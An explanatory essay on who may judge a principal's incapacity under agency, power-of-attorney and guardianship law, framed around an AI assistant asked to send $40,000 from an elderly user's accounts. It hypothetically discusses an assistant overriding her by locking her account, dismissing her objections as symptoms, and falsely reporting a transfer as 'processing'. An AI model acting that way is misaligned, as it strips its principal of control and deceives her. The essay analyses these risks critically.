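# Conflicts of interest when an AI agent judges its own principal's incapacity

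## What happens when an agent decides that its principal can no longer decide?

An agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. People appoint agents to sell houses, pay bills and talk to doctors. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and the principal keeps control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of American agency law, describes the agent as acting "subject to the principal's control". The agent must follow lawful instructions, and the principal can dismiss the agent by telling them so.

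Control of this kind works only while the principal has capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. Dementia, delirium, a stroke or a bad reaction to a drug can take that ability away. Someone else then has to decide, and someone has to judge that the principal has lost capacity. The difficulty arises when the agent makes that judgment about its own principal.

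Suppose an AI assistant manages a 74-year-old user's accounts, paying her bills and moving money between checking and savings. She tells it to send $40,000 to someone she met online a month ago. The assistant suspects that she is confused or that the recipient is defrauding her. She is the principal and the assistant is her agent, but only by analogy. Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, for example, only an adult human being (or, for property, a trust corporation) can hold a lasting power of attorney, which authorises someone to decide for a person after that person loses capacity. Statutes written for human agents don't settle what the assistant should do, but they draw on long experience of the same problem.

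### Capacity for one decision at a time

Modern capacity law mostly treats a user's capacity as her ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Courts once treated capacity as a general fact about a person, and some areas of law still do. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing at all.

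Someone can therefore lack capacity for one decision and have it for another. *LP15*, the British government's guide for people who hold health and welfare powers of attorney, gives the example of Ralph and his mother Joyce, an imaginary woman with dementia. Ralph starts by assuming that Joyce can decide for herself. Over a day he finds that she can choose her meals and clothes, but she keeps forgetting when she is free for a doctor's appointment, so he takes over the appointments and leaves the other decisions to her. Capacity also varies with fatigue, medication and surroundings, as the health lawyer Thaddeus Mason Pope explains in *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, and a patient with diminished capacity may still be able to name the person who should decide for them. The user in the $40,000 case might be unable to weigh the transfer but still able to tell the assistant to call her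 sister.

The Mental Capacity Act also presumes that she has capacity until someone establishes the contrary on the balance of probabilities. Her age alone does not establish it. Nobody may treat her as incapable before taking all practicable steps to help her decide, and this rule is directly relevant to an AI system because the system can provide some of that help. The NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for American states, defines incapacity to include an impaired ability to take in information or make decisions "even with the use of technological assistance". The assistant is a form of technological assistance, so if she can follow the transaction once it has laid out the figures in large type and explained how romance scams work, she can make the decision under either Act.

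A foolish choice does not show incapacity either. The Mental Capacity Act includes an express rule to this effect, partly for historical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, doctors used to infer incapacity whenever a patient refused treatment they thought beneficial, which left patients with no real right to refuse it. Most theorists now judge capacity by how a person reaches a decision, not by what she decides. Suppose the user replies that she knows about romance scams, puts the odds of this being one at about a third, has ample savings and no heirs, and would rather take the chance than stay lonely. Many people would disagree with her, but she has understood the risk and weighed it by her own values. Suppose instead that she repeats the warning accurately but a minute later asks whether her late husband has approved the payment. This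 resembles a case in the same encyclopedia entry, in which a woman with gangrenous feet understood her surgeons' advice and could recite it, but did not believe it applied to her and talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.

Some philosophers think this focus on process is too strict. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy, although it helped her before, because she now fears it more than death. Her reasoning is consistent with what she currently cares about most. They would still call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. The standard objection is that this test poorly protects people with unusual values, and someone who gives $40,000 to a near-stranger may well be one of them.

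A skilled liar can deceive a person whose mind is sound by giving her false information. Medical ethics distinguishes being misinformed from lacking capacity: valid consent requires capacity, and separately requires disclosure and a voluntary choice. An assistant therefore should not infer that its principal lacks capacity just because she is being scammed. The two findings also call for different remedies. Someone who is being scammed needs evidence that she can look at, such as a reverse image search on the contact's photograph.

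Many ethicists would require more ability when a mistake would do more harm, so a user would need more ability to send $40,000 than to send $40. Critics reply that ability does not vary with the stakes. A cook who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten has the same skill whether breakfast or a place at chef school depends on it. Supporters can grant this and still say that a one-in-ten chance of failure is acceptable for breakfast but too high for chef school. Requiring more ability for larger payments is a sensible way to protect people, but it also lets whoever applies the test raise the required level.

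Abilities lie on a spectrum, but a capacity assessment has to end in a yes or a no, because either the user's choice settles the matter or someone else's does. A small shift in judgment near the line therefore moves the whole decision from one party to another. Berens and Kim (2022) note in *Should Capacity Assessment Be Risk-Sensitive?* that a faulty assessment either leaves a vulnerable person unprotected or violates the autonomy of someone who could have decided. In the $40,000 case, the user loses her savings under the first error and her say over her own money under the second.

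### How to choose for someone else

When a person lacks capacity for a decision, whoever decides for them needs a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes two. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker chooses what the person would have chosen in these circumstances if they had capacity. Under best interests, the decision-maker chooses what would be good for the person, traditionally understood in generic terms such as comfort, safety and freedom from pain. On the orthodox legal view, the decision-maker should follow the person's advance instructions if there are any, otherwise infer their choice from what they valued and did, and use best interests only when too little is known for that. English law mixes the two standards, because under the Mental Capacity Act anyone deciding in a person's best interests must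 consider that person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values.

The two standards can give different answers about the $40,000. If the user spent thirty years lending money to acquaintances and didn't mind when they failed to repay it, substituted judgment might favour sending at least some of the money, while a generic view of her interests would favour keeping all of it in savings. Philosophers also disagree about whether her past or present values should guide the decision. Ronald Dworkin argued that once people lose the capacity for autonomy, their earlier convictions should govern. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, even when they can no longer work out how to pursue them, and that those present values should guide whoever decides for them. On Jaworska's view, if the user now cares more about company than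 thrift, that preference should carry weight, but it would not oblige anyone to pay a swindler to keep her company.

Both standards tell a substitute how to choose, but neither shows that a substitute is needed. The question of capacity therefore comes first, even if an AI system has years of messages and bank records that might help it predict what the user would have wanted. As long as she has capacity, that prediction isn't needed, because she has given her own answer. A decision that seems out of character with her records is at most a reason to check on her, since people with full capacity also fall in love, change their minds and give money away.

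### Comply, decline, escalate or override

The assistant has four broad responses to the instruction.

| Response | What the assistant does | Who decides about the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sends the money, perhaps after a warning | The user |
| Decline | Tells her openly that it will not send the money | The user, if she has another way to send it |
| Escalate | Passes its concern to someone who can check or act on it, such as her bank | The user, unless someone with authority steps in |
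| Override | Acts against or without her instruction on its own view of her interests, for example by locking the account | The assistant |

The agent takes over the decision only when it overrides the principal. If the assistant declines to make the transfer, it withholds only its own work, and she can still go ahead by phoning the bank or using a different service. Similarly, the *Restatement* allows a human agent to give up the role by telling the principal. The principal needs to be told, because if the assistant reports that the transfer is "processing" and quietly lets it lapse, she doesn't know that she needs another route, and the assistant has in practice decided for her.

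Declining can also harm the user, and the harm depends on how much she relies on the agent. If her eyesight is poor, the local branch has closed and the assistant holds the only working login, a refusal comes close to a veto. The agent's suspicion may also be wrong. The contact could be a contractor she found online, and the $40,000 could be due on Friday for a new roof. The Mental Capacity Act includes "failing to make the decision" among the consequences a person must understand, and an agent weighing a refusal should understand that consequence too. Escalation can harm her as well, because it reveals her private affairs to others, possibly to a relative who would like to control them. Still, after either response she can argue, go elsewhere or dismiss the assistant.

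### A conflict of interest without bad faith

Part of the assistant's difficulty is that it should follow the user's instructions and protect her, and here it can't do both. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine called this kind of clash a conflict of obligation. It distinguished this from a conflict of interest, in which circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is typically the patient's welfare and the secondary interest is often money. For the assistant, the primary interest is the user's welfare and her authority over her own affairs.

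The secondary interest is less obvious here, since software draws no salary and inherits nothing. But institutions also have conflicts of interest, and the company behind the assistant may face complaints or a lawsuit if the $40,000 disappears. The system's training may also have favoured one sort of outcome over another. Whatever the source of the interest, the agent's judgment of its principal's capacity determines how much power the agent has.

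On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not it sways anybody. Dennis Thompson (2009) argues in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that a conflict of interest is a feature of the position someone occupies, so professionals who protest that money would never affect their decisions miss the point. Outsiders usually cannot tell what motivated a particular decision, and the people who made it are not always aware of their own motives. For the same reason, an AI developer's sincere assurance that its assistant "only wants to help" would not remove the conflict, even if it were true.

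According to Thompson, a conflict of interest is more serious when undue influence could do more harm and when the decision-maker has more discretion. It is less serious when the decision-maker is accountable to independent reviewers who can examine the decision. The assistant has a lot of discretion, because "use or weigh" can be interpreted loosely or strictly and the threshold for capacity may change with the stakes, but accountability is the bigger problem.

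When an agent finds that its principal lacks capacity, that finding removes the principal's authority to correct the agent. Suppose the assistant concludes that the user lacks capacity and locks the account, and she objects. If it had only paid the wrong bill, she could tell it to fix the mistake and get rid of it if it refused. But the assistant has now judged her unable to make this decision, so by its own finding her instruction no longer binds it. If she gets angry, it may read the anger as another symptom. If she tries to dismiss it, it may treat the dismissal as invalid, because under the Mental Capacity Act a person can revoke a power of attorney only while they have the capacity to do so.

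Assessing capacity separately for each decision partly addresses this conflict. A user who cannot weigh a $40,000 transfer may still be able to dismiss an assistant, so an agent that followed this rule would treat the dismissal as a separate question. But the agent would still be the one judging whether the user could dismiss it. It would also have to notice if the user had regained capacity by the next morning and recognize that its own authority should end.

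Under ordinary agency law, an agent gains nothing by finding that its principal is incapacitated. The *Restatement* provides that a principal's loss of capacity to do something normally ends the agent's authority to do it, once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it. A power of attorney can instead let the agent's authority survive the principal's incapacity, or even begin with it. People have good reason to sign one, since the alternative may be a court case at an already difficult time. But the agent's power then depends on a finding about the principal, so the law often relies on a doctor, a judge or another outsider to make that finding.

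## Who may certify incapacity under powers of attorney and guardianship, and why not simply the agent?

Suppose the 74-year-old user signed a power of attorney some years ago and named her sister as agent. The sister hears about the $40,000 and wants to stop it. Before she can overrule the user, someone has to find that the user lacks capacity. Some legal systems give that job to a clinician with no family tie to either woman, while others let the sister do it.

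### Section 109 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act

Under Section 109 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the American model statute, an agent's authority begins by default as soon as the principal signs. The sister could start paying bills the next morning, while the user was in good health. The user would keep control of her own accounts and could still revoke the power.

If the user would rather have the power wait until she needs it, she can make it a springing power by writing that it takes effect only on her incapacity. Section 109 then provides for the finding as follows:

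1. The user can name one or more people in the document to make the finding. They have to put it in writing or in some other record.
2. If she names nobody, or the person she named is unable or unwilling to act, a physician can find that she is impaired. States can add licensed psychologists.
3. The Act also treats people as incapacitated when they are missing, detained or unable to return to the United States. In those cases the fallback certifier is a lawyer, a judge or an appropriate government official.

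A certifier needs medical information, so anyone the user has named to certify her incapacity counts as her "personal representative" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. That person can read her records and talk to her doctors, but section 109 gives them no power over her treatment.

These steps do not exclude the agent. NCCUSL confirms in its official comment that the principal "may authorize the agent or someone else" to verify that she has lost capacity. The sister could therefore hold a power that takes effect when she herself states in writing that the user is incapacitated. Under the comment, the fallback physician may decide only when nobody has yet made a determination, so nobody could use that route to challenge the sister's finding.

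A user who disagreed with her sister's finding could still try to revoke the power or go to court. Section 116 lets the principal, her close relatives, her caregiver, a protective agency and a bank that the agent has asked to accept the power, among others, ask a judge to review the agent's conduct. If someone else files the petition and the principal wants it dropped, the judge must dismiss it unless he or she finds that the principal lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority. In a serious dispute, a court can therefore end up deciding whether the principal has capacity after the agent has already done so.

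NCCUSL prefers that people avoid springing powers. In its comment, it bases the default rule on the view that an agent who can be trusted to act under a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. This view is largely persuasive, because under a springing power the sister would take over just when the user could no longer check her own bank statements. If the user wouldn't trust her sister with the login today, she has little reason to trust her with it then.

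Some clients prefer springing powers to immediate ones. The comment cites a 2002 national survey, which drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, mostly through bar associations and other groups of probate and elder-law specialists. Of the lawyers who answered, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23% said they preferred springing ones, and 16% saw no trend. Even so, 89% thought a statute should authorise springing powers. The figures on client preferences are lawyers' impressions, and they may partly reflect the lawyers' own advice, since clients often want what their lawyer recommends.

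NCCUSL guesses that people who choose springing powers want privacy and hope never to need an agent. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Enduring Power of Attorney* (1990) compares such a power to a will, which gives an executor no authority until the person who made it dies. Nobody takes that delay as a sign of distrust, because the executor isn't needed until then. The user might likewise trust her sister completely and still not want a second person running her accounts while she can run them herself, so the trust argument doesn't really address her preference.

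An immediate power does have a practical advantage, which the Canadian commission also recognised. Many people decline so gradually that nobody can name the day they lost capacity, and an agent who already has authority doesn't need to. If the user forgets the electricity bill, the sister can pay it without deciding whether the user still has capacity.

The advantage disappears when the user and her sister disagree. If the user insists on sending the $40,000 and the sister refuses to allow it, somebody has to decide whether the user's instruction still counts and whether she can still revoke the power. An AI assistant that holds the login is in much the same position as a sister with an immediate power. It can already move the money, and finding that the user lacks capacity would give it a reason to disregard her. NCCUSL's argument about whom to trust with access doesn't settle who should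 make that finding.

### States that want an outsider

Some states that allow springing powers set stricter requirements for the fallback certifier. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.125.090 Power of attorney* (2016) requires that a physician or psychologist who certifies impairment have personally examined the principal and not be related by blood or marriage to the principal or the agent. The sister's husband could not sign even if he were a doctor, nor could a doctor who had only read the file. Michigan, which adopted the NCCUSL text in 2023, did not add these conditions to its section 109.

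Washington's rule still protects only a principal who has not named anyone to make the finding. A principal may name "one or more persons," and the section does not exclude the agent or the agent's relatives, so she may deliberately choose her sister.

Some laws do not let the agent certify incapacity for medical decisions. Under New York's Public Health Law, as FindLaw reproduces it, the attending practitioner decides whether a patient who has appointed a health-care agent has lost capacity. If the agent requests a determination, the practitioner must make one. A clinician who is also the patient's agent may not make the determination. The practitioner must record the cause, nature, extent and probable duration of the incapacity, and needs a second clinician's agreement before anyone withdraws or withholds life-sustaining treatment.

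Under New York's rules, the practitioner must also confirm that the patient still lacks capacity before following the agent's later decisions. If the patient recovers, the agent's authority stops, and it resumes only after a new finding. Section 109 of the power of attorney act has no comparable procedure. A principal who recovers after a springing power has taken effect can revoke it, but the section doesn't require anyone to check whether she has recovered.

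The Uniform Law Commission, which also drafted section 109, takes a similar approach in its newer *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023). The Act requires a finding based on a contemporaneous examination. A physician or psychologist can make the finding, and states can add physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers with the right training. Another professional responsible for the patient's care can make it if a decision is urgent and none of the others is available. The Act disqualifies the patient's family, the person she lives with as a couple and that person's descendants. It also disqualifies her surrogate, a term that includes an agent, and the surrogate's family.

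These rules separate the certifier from the agent, but they don't make the certifier disinterested. The clinician who finds that a patient cannot refuse an operation may be the one who recommended it. Someone with no interest in the patient's money can still have a strong view about what she ought to choose, as shown by doctors' old habit of treating refusal as incapacity.

### When the principal objects

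The 2023 Act also covers cases in which a patient disputes a clinician's finding that she lacks capacity. According to the Uniform Law Commission, state statutes typically have no provision for this.

Whoever finds that a person lacks capacity must tell her or the professional responsible for her care as soon as reasonably feasible, and that professional must inform her and her surrogate. She can then object aloud, in writing or by any other act that clearly shows her objection, without filing a form or hiring a lawyer.

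Once she objects to the finding, everyone must treat her as having capacity unless she withdraws the objection, a court finds that she lacks capacity, she needs a treatment decision promptly to avoid imminent death or serious harm to her health, or a second qualified professional who is not a relative or partner of the first confirms the finding. If she is asking for life-sustaining treatment and the finding would be used to withhold it, only a court can overrule her, even if a second professional agrees with the first.

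The patient, her clinicians, the institution treating her and people interested in her welfare can also seek judicial review. The court must appoint a lawyer or a guardian ad litem (someone who looks after a person's interests in a case), depending on which version a state adopts. The model text suggests a hearing within seven days and a ruling within seven days after that. The judge can find incapacity only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that English courts use.

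Some states have begun to adopt these rules. Delaware enacted a law with a right to object in September 2024 (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, *Attorney ad litem*, 2024), and Utah's version took effect on 1 January 2026 (Justia, *Notice of finding of lack of capacity*, 2025). New York goes further in one respect. If a principal there objects to the finding, or to a decision by her health-care agent, her objection prevails until a court rules that she lacks capacity, even if a second doctor agrees with the finding.

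These rules all concern health care, so they would not govern the $40,000. Their emergency exceptions would also fit it badly, because a bank transfer can become irreversible within hours without threatening anyone's health. Lawyers and brokers have narrower interim options when they suspect exploitation. But the basic idea behind the health care rules would apply easily enough to money. The person who made the first finding of incapacity shouldn't also decide whether the objection to it is a symptom of that incapacity.

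### England and Wales let the agent judge

In English law, by contrast, an agent with authority over someone's personal welfare may make those decisions when the principal lacks capacity, or when the agent "reasonably believes" that she does (*Mental Capacity Act 2005*, section 11). The Act doesn't require a doctor's certificate. A similar rule protects carers who wash, feed or treat someone without valid consent. They are not liable for the lack of consent if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacked capacity, and reasonably believed both that she did and that they were acting in her best interests.

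England's rule that the agent judges incapacity is also a default. The principal can put conditions in a lasting power of attorney, such as requiring a doctor's opinion first. Washington's default is that an outsider makes the finding, unless the principal chooses someone else.

An agent can, however, use a power over property and finances while the principal still has capacity, according to LP15, the official guide *How to be a health and welfare attorney*. An English sister would therefore have something close to an American immediate power over the $40,000, subject to the Act's presumption that the user has capacity.

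Forming a reasonable belief about a person's capacity takes less work than a medical assessment. According to the guide, an agent sometimes need only consider the person's past decisions and whether she can probably make this one today. If she has been confused about medical treatment before, the agent may reasonably conclude that she will need help with such decisions or be unable to make them. If her condition is stable or getting worse, the agent needn't reassess her each time she makes an everyday decision, such as what to wear. An agent who is unsure can ask her doctor for an assessment or talk to friends, family and care staff who see her often.

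The shortcut of relying on earlier findings is sensible for choices about clothes and breakfast, but it carries a risk for larger decisions. An agent who wrongly decided last spring that the user couldn't follow her finances could cite that finding as a reason to think so again. The guide partly guards against this by telling agents to check more often when capacity fluctuates, but the agent also decides whether it fluctuates.

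English law relies on other controls instead of a certificate. The agent can't act under the power until it is registered with the Office of the Public Guardian, a government body. The agent must follow the Act's principles and consult the people who care for the principal where practicable and appropriate. The guide also advises agents to keep a record of important decisions, whom they consulted and any disputes. Some actions have stricter conditions. For example, an agent may restrain the principal, which includes using or threatening force to do something she resists, only if the agent reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her and the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

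The Public Guardian investigates concerns about agents, which may come from fellow agents, relatives or others involved in the principal's care. The Court of Protection sits above the Public Guardian. It hears cases about people who may lack capacity and can declare whether someone has capacity for a particular decision. If the principal lacks the capacity to supervise the agent, the court can order the agent to produce reports, accounts and records. If she lacks the capacity to revoke the power, the court can revoke it when the agent has exceeded their authority or acted against her best interests.

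Most of this happens after the agent has acted. Because the test is reasonable belief, an agent can be wrong about the principal's capacity and still have acted within their authority, in which case a principal who could have decided for herself can lose that choice. Still, the agent must have grounds that a court can examine, which not every system has required. Under a 1988 New York statute that the Law Reform Commission of British Columbia studied, a springing power took effect once the person named in the document declared in writing that the triggering event had occurred, whether or not it had.

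### Detention and Article 12(4)

English law is stricter when the consequence is detention. A lasting power of attorney does not by itself allow an agent to deprive the principal of her liberty. When a hospital or care home wants to detain someone who lacks capacity to consent, a supervisory body, usually the local council, appoints assessors. According to Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, an assessor must not have a financial interest in the person's case or be related to the person or to anyone with such an interest. Assessors also need experience with people who have similar needs, such as older people or people with brain injuries.

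The owner of a care home that charges £1,500 a week for a room therefore can't assess whether the resident should be kept there, and neither can the owner's daughter. English law lets relatives judge capacity every day as agents, so their judgment evidently has some value in law, but the law requires an independent assessor when a wrong finding could lead to someone being confined.

International law supports a sliding scale of this sort. Article 12(4) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires safeguards for all measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity, in proportion to how far the measures affect the person. The measures must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, and be "free of conflict of interest and undue influence". They must also fit the person's circumstances, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular review by a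 competent, independent and impartial authority or court.

Article 12(4) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities doesn't specify who must make an incapacity finding. One could read its conflict-of-interest clause as forbidding an agent to certify incapacity, particularly an agent who will inherit from the principal. One could also argue that independent review and proportionate limits satisfy the clause, at least for minor decisions. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it, so Article 12(4) does not bind American states.

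The UN committee that monitors the convention takes a more radical view. In a 2014 general comment, it interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making with support for the person's own decisions, and it rejected tests that take away legal capacity because someone's decision-making skills are poor. On that reading, nobody should certify incapacity, however well qualified they are. Some governments disagree. Canada, for instance, ratified the convention with a declaration that it could continue to use substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. The committee's position has some force in the $40,000 case, where helping the user make their own decision might settle the matter without anyone having to judge the user's capacity.

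### Guardianship divides the work

If the user never signed a power of attorney, or if the agent she named is the problem, someone can ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator. She may not have chosen this person or want a guardian or conservator at all, so the law splits the process among more people. The main American model is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, which the Uniform Law Commission released in 2017.

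Suppose the sister petitions the court to make her conservator of the user's money. She can describe the online contact and produce bank statements, but she cannot make the finding of incapacity herself. The *2017 legislative summary* (2017), a review of changes in guardianship law, notes that the uniform act requires a court-appointed visitor to investigate. Under Colorado's guardianship statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the visitor must interview the person face to face and explain, as far as the person can understand, what the petition asks for and how the proceeding could affect her.

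The user may also get a lawyer. States that adopt the 2017 act can choose to appoint one whenever someone files a petition, or only when the person asks. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017), a lawyer appointed under the act must argue for what the client wants. Everyone else involved may be trying to work out what would be good for her, but if she wants to keep control of her savings and send some to a man she has never met, her lawyer has to make that case.

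A professional evaluator may then examine her. Washington's version of the conservatorship rule, in Justia's *Professional evaluation* (2019), requires the court to order an evaluation if she requests one. If she does not, the court must still order one unless it finds that it already has enough information about her needs and abilities. The 2017 act excludes evaluators who would gain or lose from the outcome or who have another conflict of interest. The judge makes the final decision and needs clear and convincing evidence to appoint a guardian or conservator.

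The person who wants the power starts the case, but other people investigate it, argue against it, supply expertise and decide it. The separation is incomplete. If the user doesn't know to ask for an evaluation, a judge who thinks the file is adequate can skip it, and in a state that appoints lawyers only on request, the user may have no lawyer to tell her to ask. The petitioner also chooses when to file and what the court sees first. In its comment on another section of the power of attorney act, NCCUSL mentions petitions filed solely to thwart an existing agent and gain control of a vulnerable principal. To discourage these, the act leaves the agent's authority in place unless the court limits it, and under an optional clause, judges must appoint the guardian the principal nominated unless there is good reason not to.

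Even after a court finds that someone lacks capacity, the person appointed to decide for them must still judge what they can decide themselves. In England the court can appoint a deputy, roughly equivalent to a guardian. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a deputy has no power over a decision if the deputy knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the person can make it. The deputy must therefore keep track of what the person can do, sometimes years after the court's ruling. But the court can require deputies to submit reports and to give financial security in case they misuse their position.

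### Testing the reasons for an outside certifier

The obvious reason not to let the sister certify incapacity is self-dealing. If she expects to inherit from the user, any money the user gives away reduces her share. But American power of attorney law doesn't try to remove such conflicts. NCCUSL acknowledges that most agents are relatives whose interests conflict with the principal's through joint property or inheritance. The traditional rule required agents to act solely for the principal's benefit, but under the uniform act, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest isn't liable just because she also benefits.

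An outside certifier also deals with only part of the problem. The certificate protects the user against her sister taking over while the user can still decide for herself. Once the doctor confirms that the user has lost capacity, however, the sister has the same access to the money as she would under an immediate power. If she intends to steal it, record-keeping and court review are more likely to catch her than the certificate is.

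That harm is serious because it removes the person best placed to watch the agent. Under the uniform act, only a few people can demand an account of the agent's transactions, including the principal, her guardian or other fiduciary, and a protective agency. NCCUSL kept the list short to protect her privacy, reasoning that a principal with capacity should control who sees her finances. Once she can no longer demand an account, a guardian can do so for her, but she may not have one. NCCUSL comments that in many cases the broader right to petition a court may then be the only way to detect and stop an abusive agent.

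English law lets agents judge capacity and also provides for someone to watch them. However, both the Public Guardian's investigations and the American right to petition depend on somebody noticing something is wrong. A woman whose three children visit on Sundays has people who might notice. The user in the $40,000 case may have only a sister who lives far away and an AI assistant that handles her messages, calendar and bank alerts. If the assistant decided that she lacked capacity, it would control many of the channels through which anyone else might learn of the decision.

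A bank that receives a springing power can't tell from the document whether the principal has lost capacity. The British Columbia commission thought a bank would be justified in being very cautious, and that the agent might struggle to persuade anyone unless others could establish the triggering event easily, objectively and independently of the agent. The commission liked New York's 1988 solution because it gave the bank something definite to rely on. A principal could name her own doctor, whose declaration would settle the matter.

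A bank can do without independent evidence if it knows it won't be liable should the agent's evidence turn out to be wrong. The uniform act provides this protection through a form on which agents certify, under penalty of perjury, that to their knowledge the event that triggers the power has occurred. A bank that receives a notarised power may rely on this statement in good faith without investigating. In states that adopt the act's broader version, a bank that asks for the certification must generally accept the power within five business days of receiving the certification, unless it has one of the listed grounds for refusal, such as a good-faith report to adult protective services that the agent may be abusing the principal.

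NCCUSL was so accommodating because banks and others did not always readily accept powers of attorney. In the 2002 survey, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting them accepted, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. If nobody accepts a power, the family has to go to court for a guardianship, which is what the principal was trying to avoid. The drawback, which the comment acknowledges, is that the principal bears the risk of an invalid power. The need for proof is therefore a weak argument for an independent certifier, since agents can supply the proof themselves if the law lets principals bear the risk of the agents' mistakes.

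There is also a strong practical argument for letting agents judge. If capacity is assessed separately for each decision, an agent who helps someone all day faces dozens of small capacity questions. Ralph could hardly call a doctor each time his mother forgot an appointment. A single certificate covering every decision would avoid this, but it would treat someone who can't manage investments as unable to buy groceries too. Requiring an outside opinion for every decision would be unworkable, and agents would probably ignore the requirement. In 1970, when a principal's incapacity still ended an agent's authority in England, the Law Commission found that many agents carried on anyway. It thought they performed a valuable service and that the court could not have coped with all their cases.

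Separation therefore makes most sense for the findings that matter most and that the principal disputes. The 2023 health-care act requires an outside clinician even for the first finding, but reserves the second clinician and the judge for patients who object. A legal system could combine this with the English rule, so that the agent would make routine judgments of incapacity on a reasonable belief but lose authority over a contested decision until someone else had examined the principal. The user's sister or assistant could then handle the electricity bill without a doctor's letter. If the user said she knew what she was doing and told them to send money, neither could overrule her just by finding that she lacked capacity.

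## Do independent assessors judge capacity well, and do they prevent abuse?

Suppose the user disputes her sister's finding, and a doctor who knows neither of them comes to examine her. Rules that call for an outsider assume that the doctor will usually reach the right answer and won't favor whoever arranged the visit. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly with hospital patients and criminal offenders rather than people who want to send money to strangers. It is harder to test whether an outside examination stops agents from abusing their power.

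### Ward staff compared with a psychiatrist

*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 consecutive patients on an internal medicine ward in Lausanne, Switzerland, within 72 hours of admission. Thirty-eight were unconscious or so impaired that they couldn't communicate or recall their name or date of birth, and the researchers counted them as incapable without further testing. A senior psychiatrist interviewed the other 157 and found that 14 could not consent to treatment.

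The patient's resident, nurse, chief resident and family doctor each gave a separate yes-or-no opinion, without knowing the psychiatrist's answer. A research fellow also gave every patient the Mini-Mental State Examination and the Silberfeld questionnaire. The first is a short test of general cognitive function, scored out of 30. The second takes 30 to 45 minutes and has questions about two imaginary medical cases, then about the patient's own.

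Sensitivity and specificity measure each assessor's accuracy against the psychiatrist's judgment, which is treated as correct. Sensitivity is the share of people lacking capacity whom the assessor identifies as lacking it. Specificity is the share of people with capacity whom the assessor identifies as having it. An assessor with low sensitivity leaves vulnerable people unprotected, while one with low specificity wrongly judges people with capacity to lack it.

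| Assessor or test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 35.7% | 96.5% |
| Nurse | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| Chief resident | 57.1% | 96.5% |
| Family doctor | 36.3% | 97.8% |
| Majority of resident, nurse and chief resident | 78.6% | 94.3% |
| Silberfeld questionnaire | 35.7% | 91.6% |
| Mini-Mental State Examination | 57.1% | 88.8% |

The chief residents are the closest match to a single experienced doctor signing a certificate. They missed 6 of the 14 patients who lacked capacity and wrongly classed about 5 of the other 143 as incapable. Although their specificity was 96.5%, nearly four in ten of the about 13 patients they found incapable had capacity.

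That proportion depends heavily on how many of the people examined lack capacity. If a doctor with the same sensitivity and specificity examined 1,000 people of whom only 20 lacked capacity, the doctor would correctly identify about 11 of them and wrongly find that about 34 others lacked capacity, so about three quarters of the incapacity findings would be wrong. A much larger share of a certifier's incapacity findings will be correct if the certifier sees only people about whom someone already has good reason to worry than if the certifier screens everybody.

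Fassassi and colleagues conclude that the team judged capacity better than any individual or test, but their figure for the team is higher than a strict majority vote could produce. They report that the team identified 78.6% of the 14 patients, which is 11. The resident, nurse and chief resident identified 5, 7 and 8 patients, a total of 20 correct identifications. A majority of three requires two correct identifications per patient, so a strict majority vote could have found at most 10 patients.

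Their data on disagreement may be more useful. The three staff members disagreed about 22 patients, and the psychiatrist found that 11 of those lacked capacity, compared with 3 of the other 135. This supports asking for a second opinion in disputed cases, as the 2023 American health-care act does.

The tests did worse partly because a person can have a good memory and still be unable to weigh a decision. One patient scored 29 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination but refused investigation of a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs. Conversely, 16 of the 24 patients whose scores suggested cognitive impairment could consent. If a user forgets the date, a doctor has reason to look further, but the user may still fully understand what it means to send $40,000 to someone she has never met.

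Only 14 patients were incapable, so classifying one of them differently changes sensitivity by about seven percentage points. One psychiatrist also decided which answers were correct, so the table shows agreement with her judgment.

### Doctors notice incapacity when patients refuse

Clinicians in these studies miss incapacity more often than they wrongly find it. Sugano, Okuyama and colleagues (2015), in *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy*, assessed 114 people aged 65 or over who were about to start or had just started chemotherapy in Nagoya, Japan. Using a structured interview, psychiatrists judged that 28 had some degree of incapacity. The patients' own doctors identified 3 of the 28 and judged no other patient incapable. Half of the 28 were only one step below full competence on the interview's five-level scale, but the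 doctors still missed at least 11 of the 14 who were more seriously impaired.

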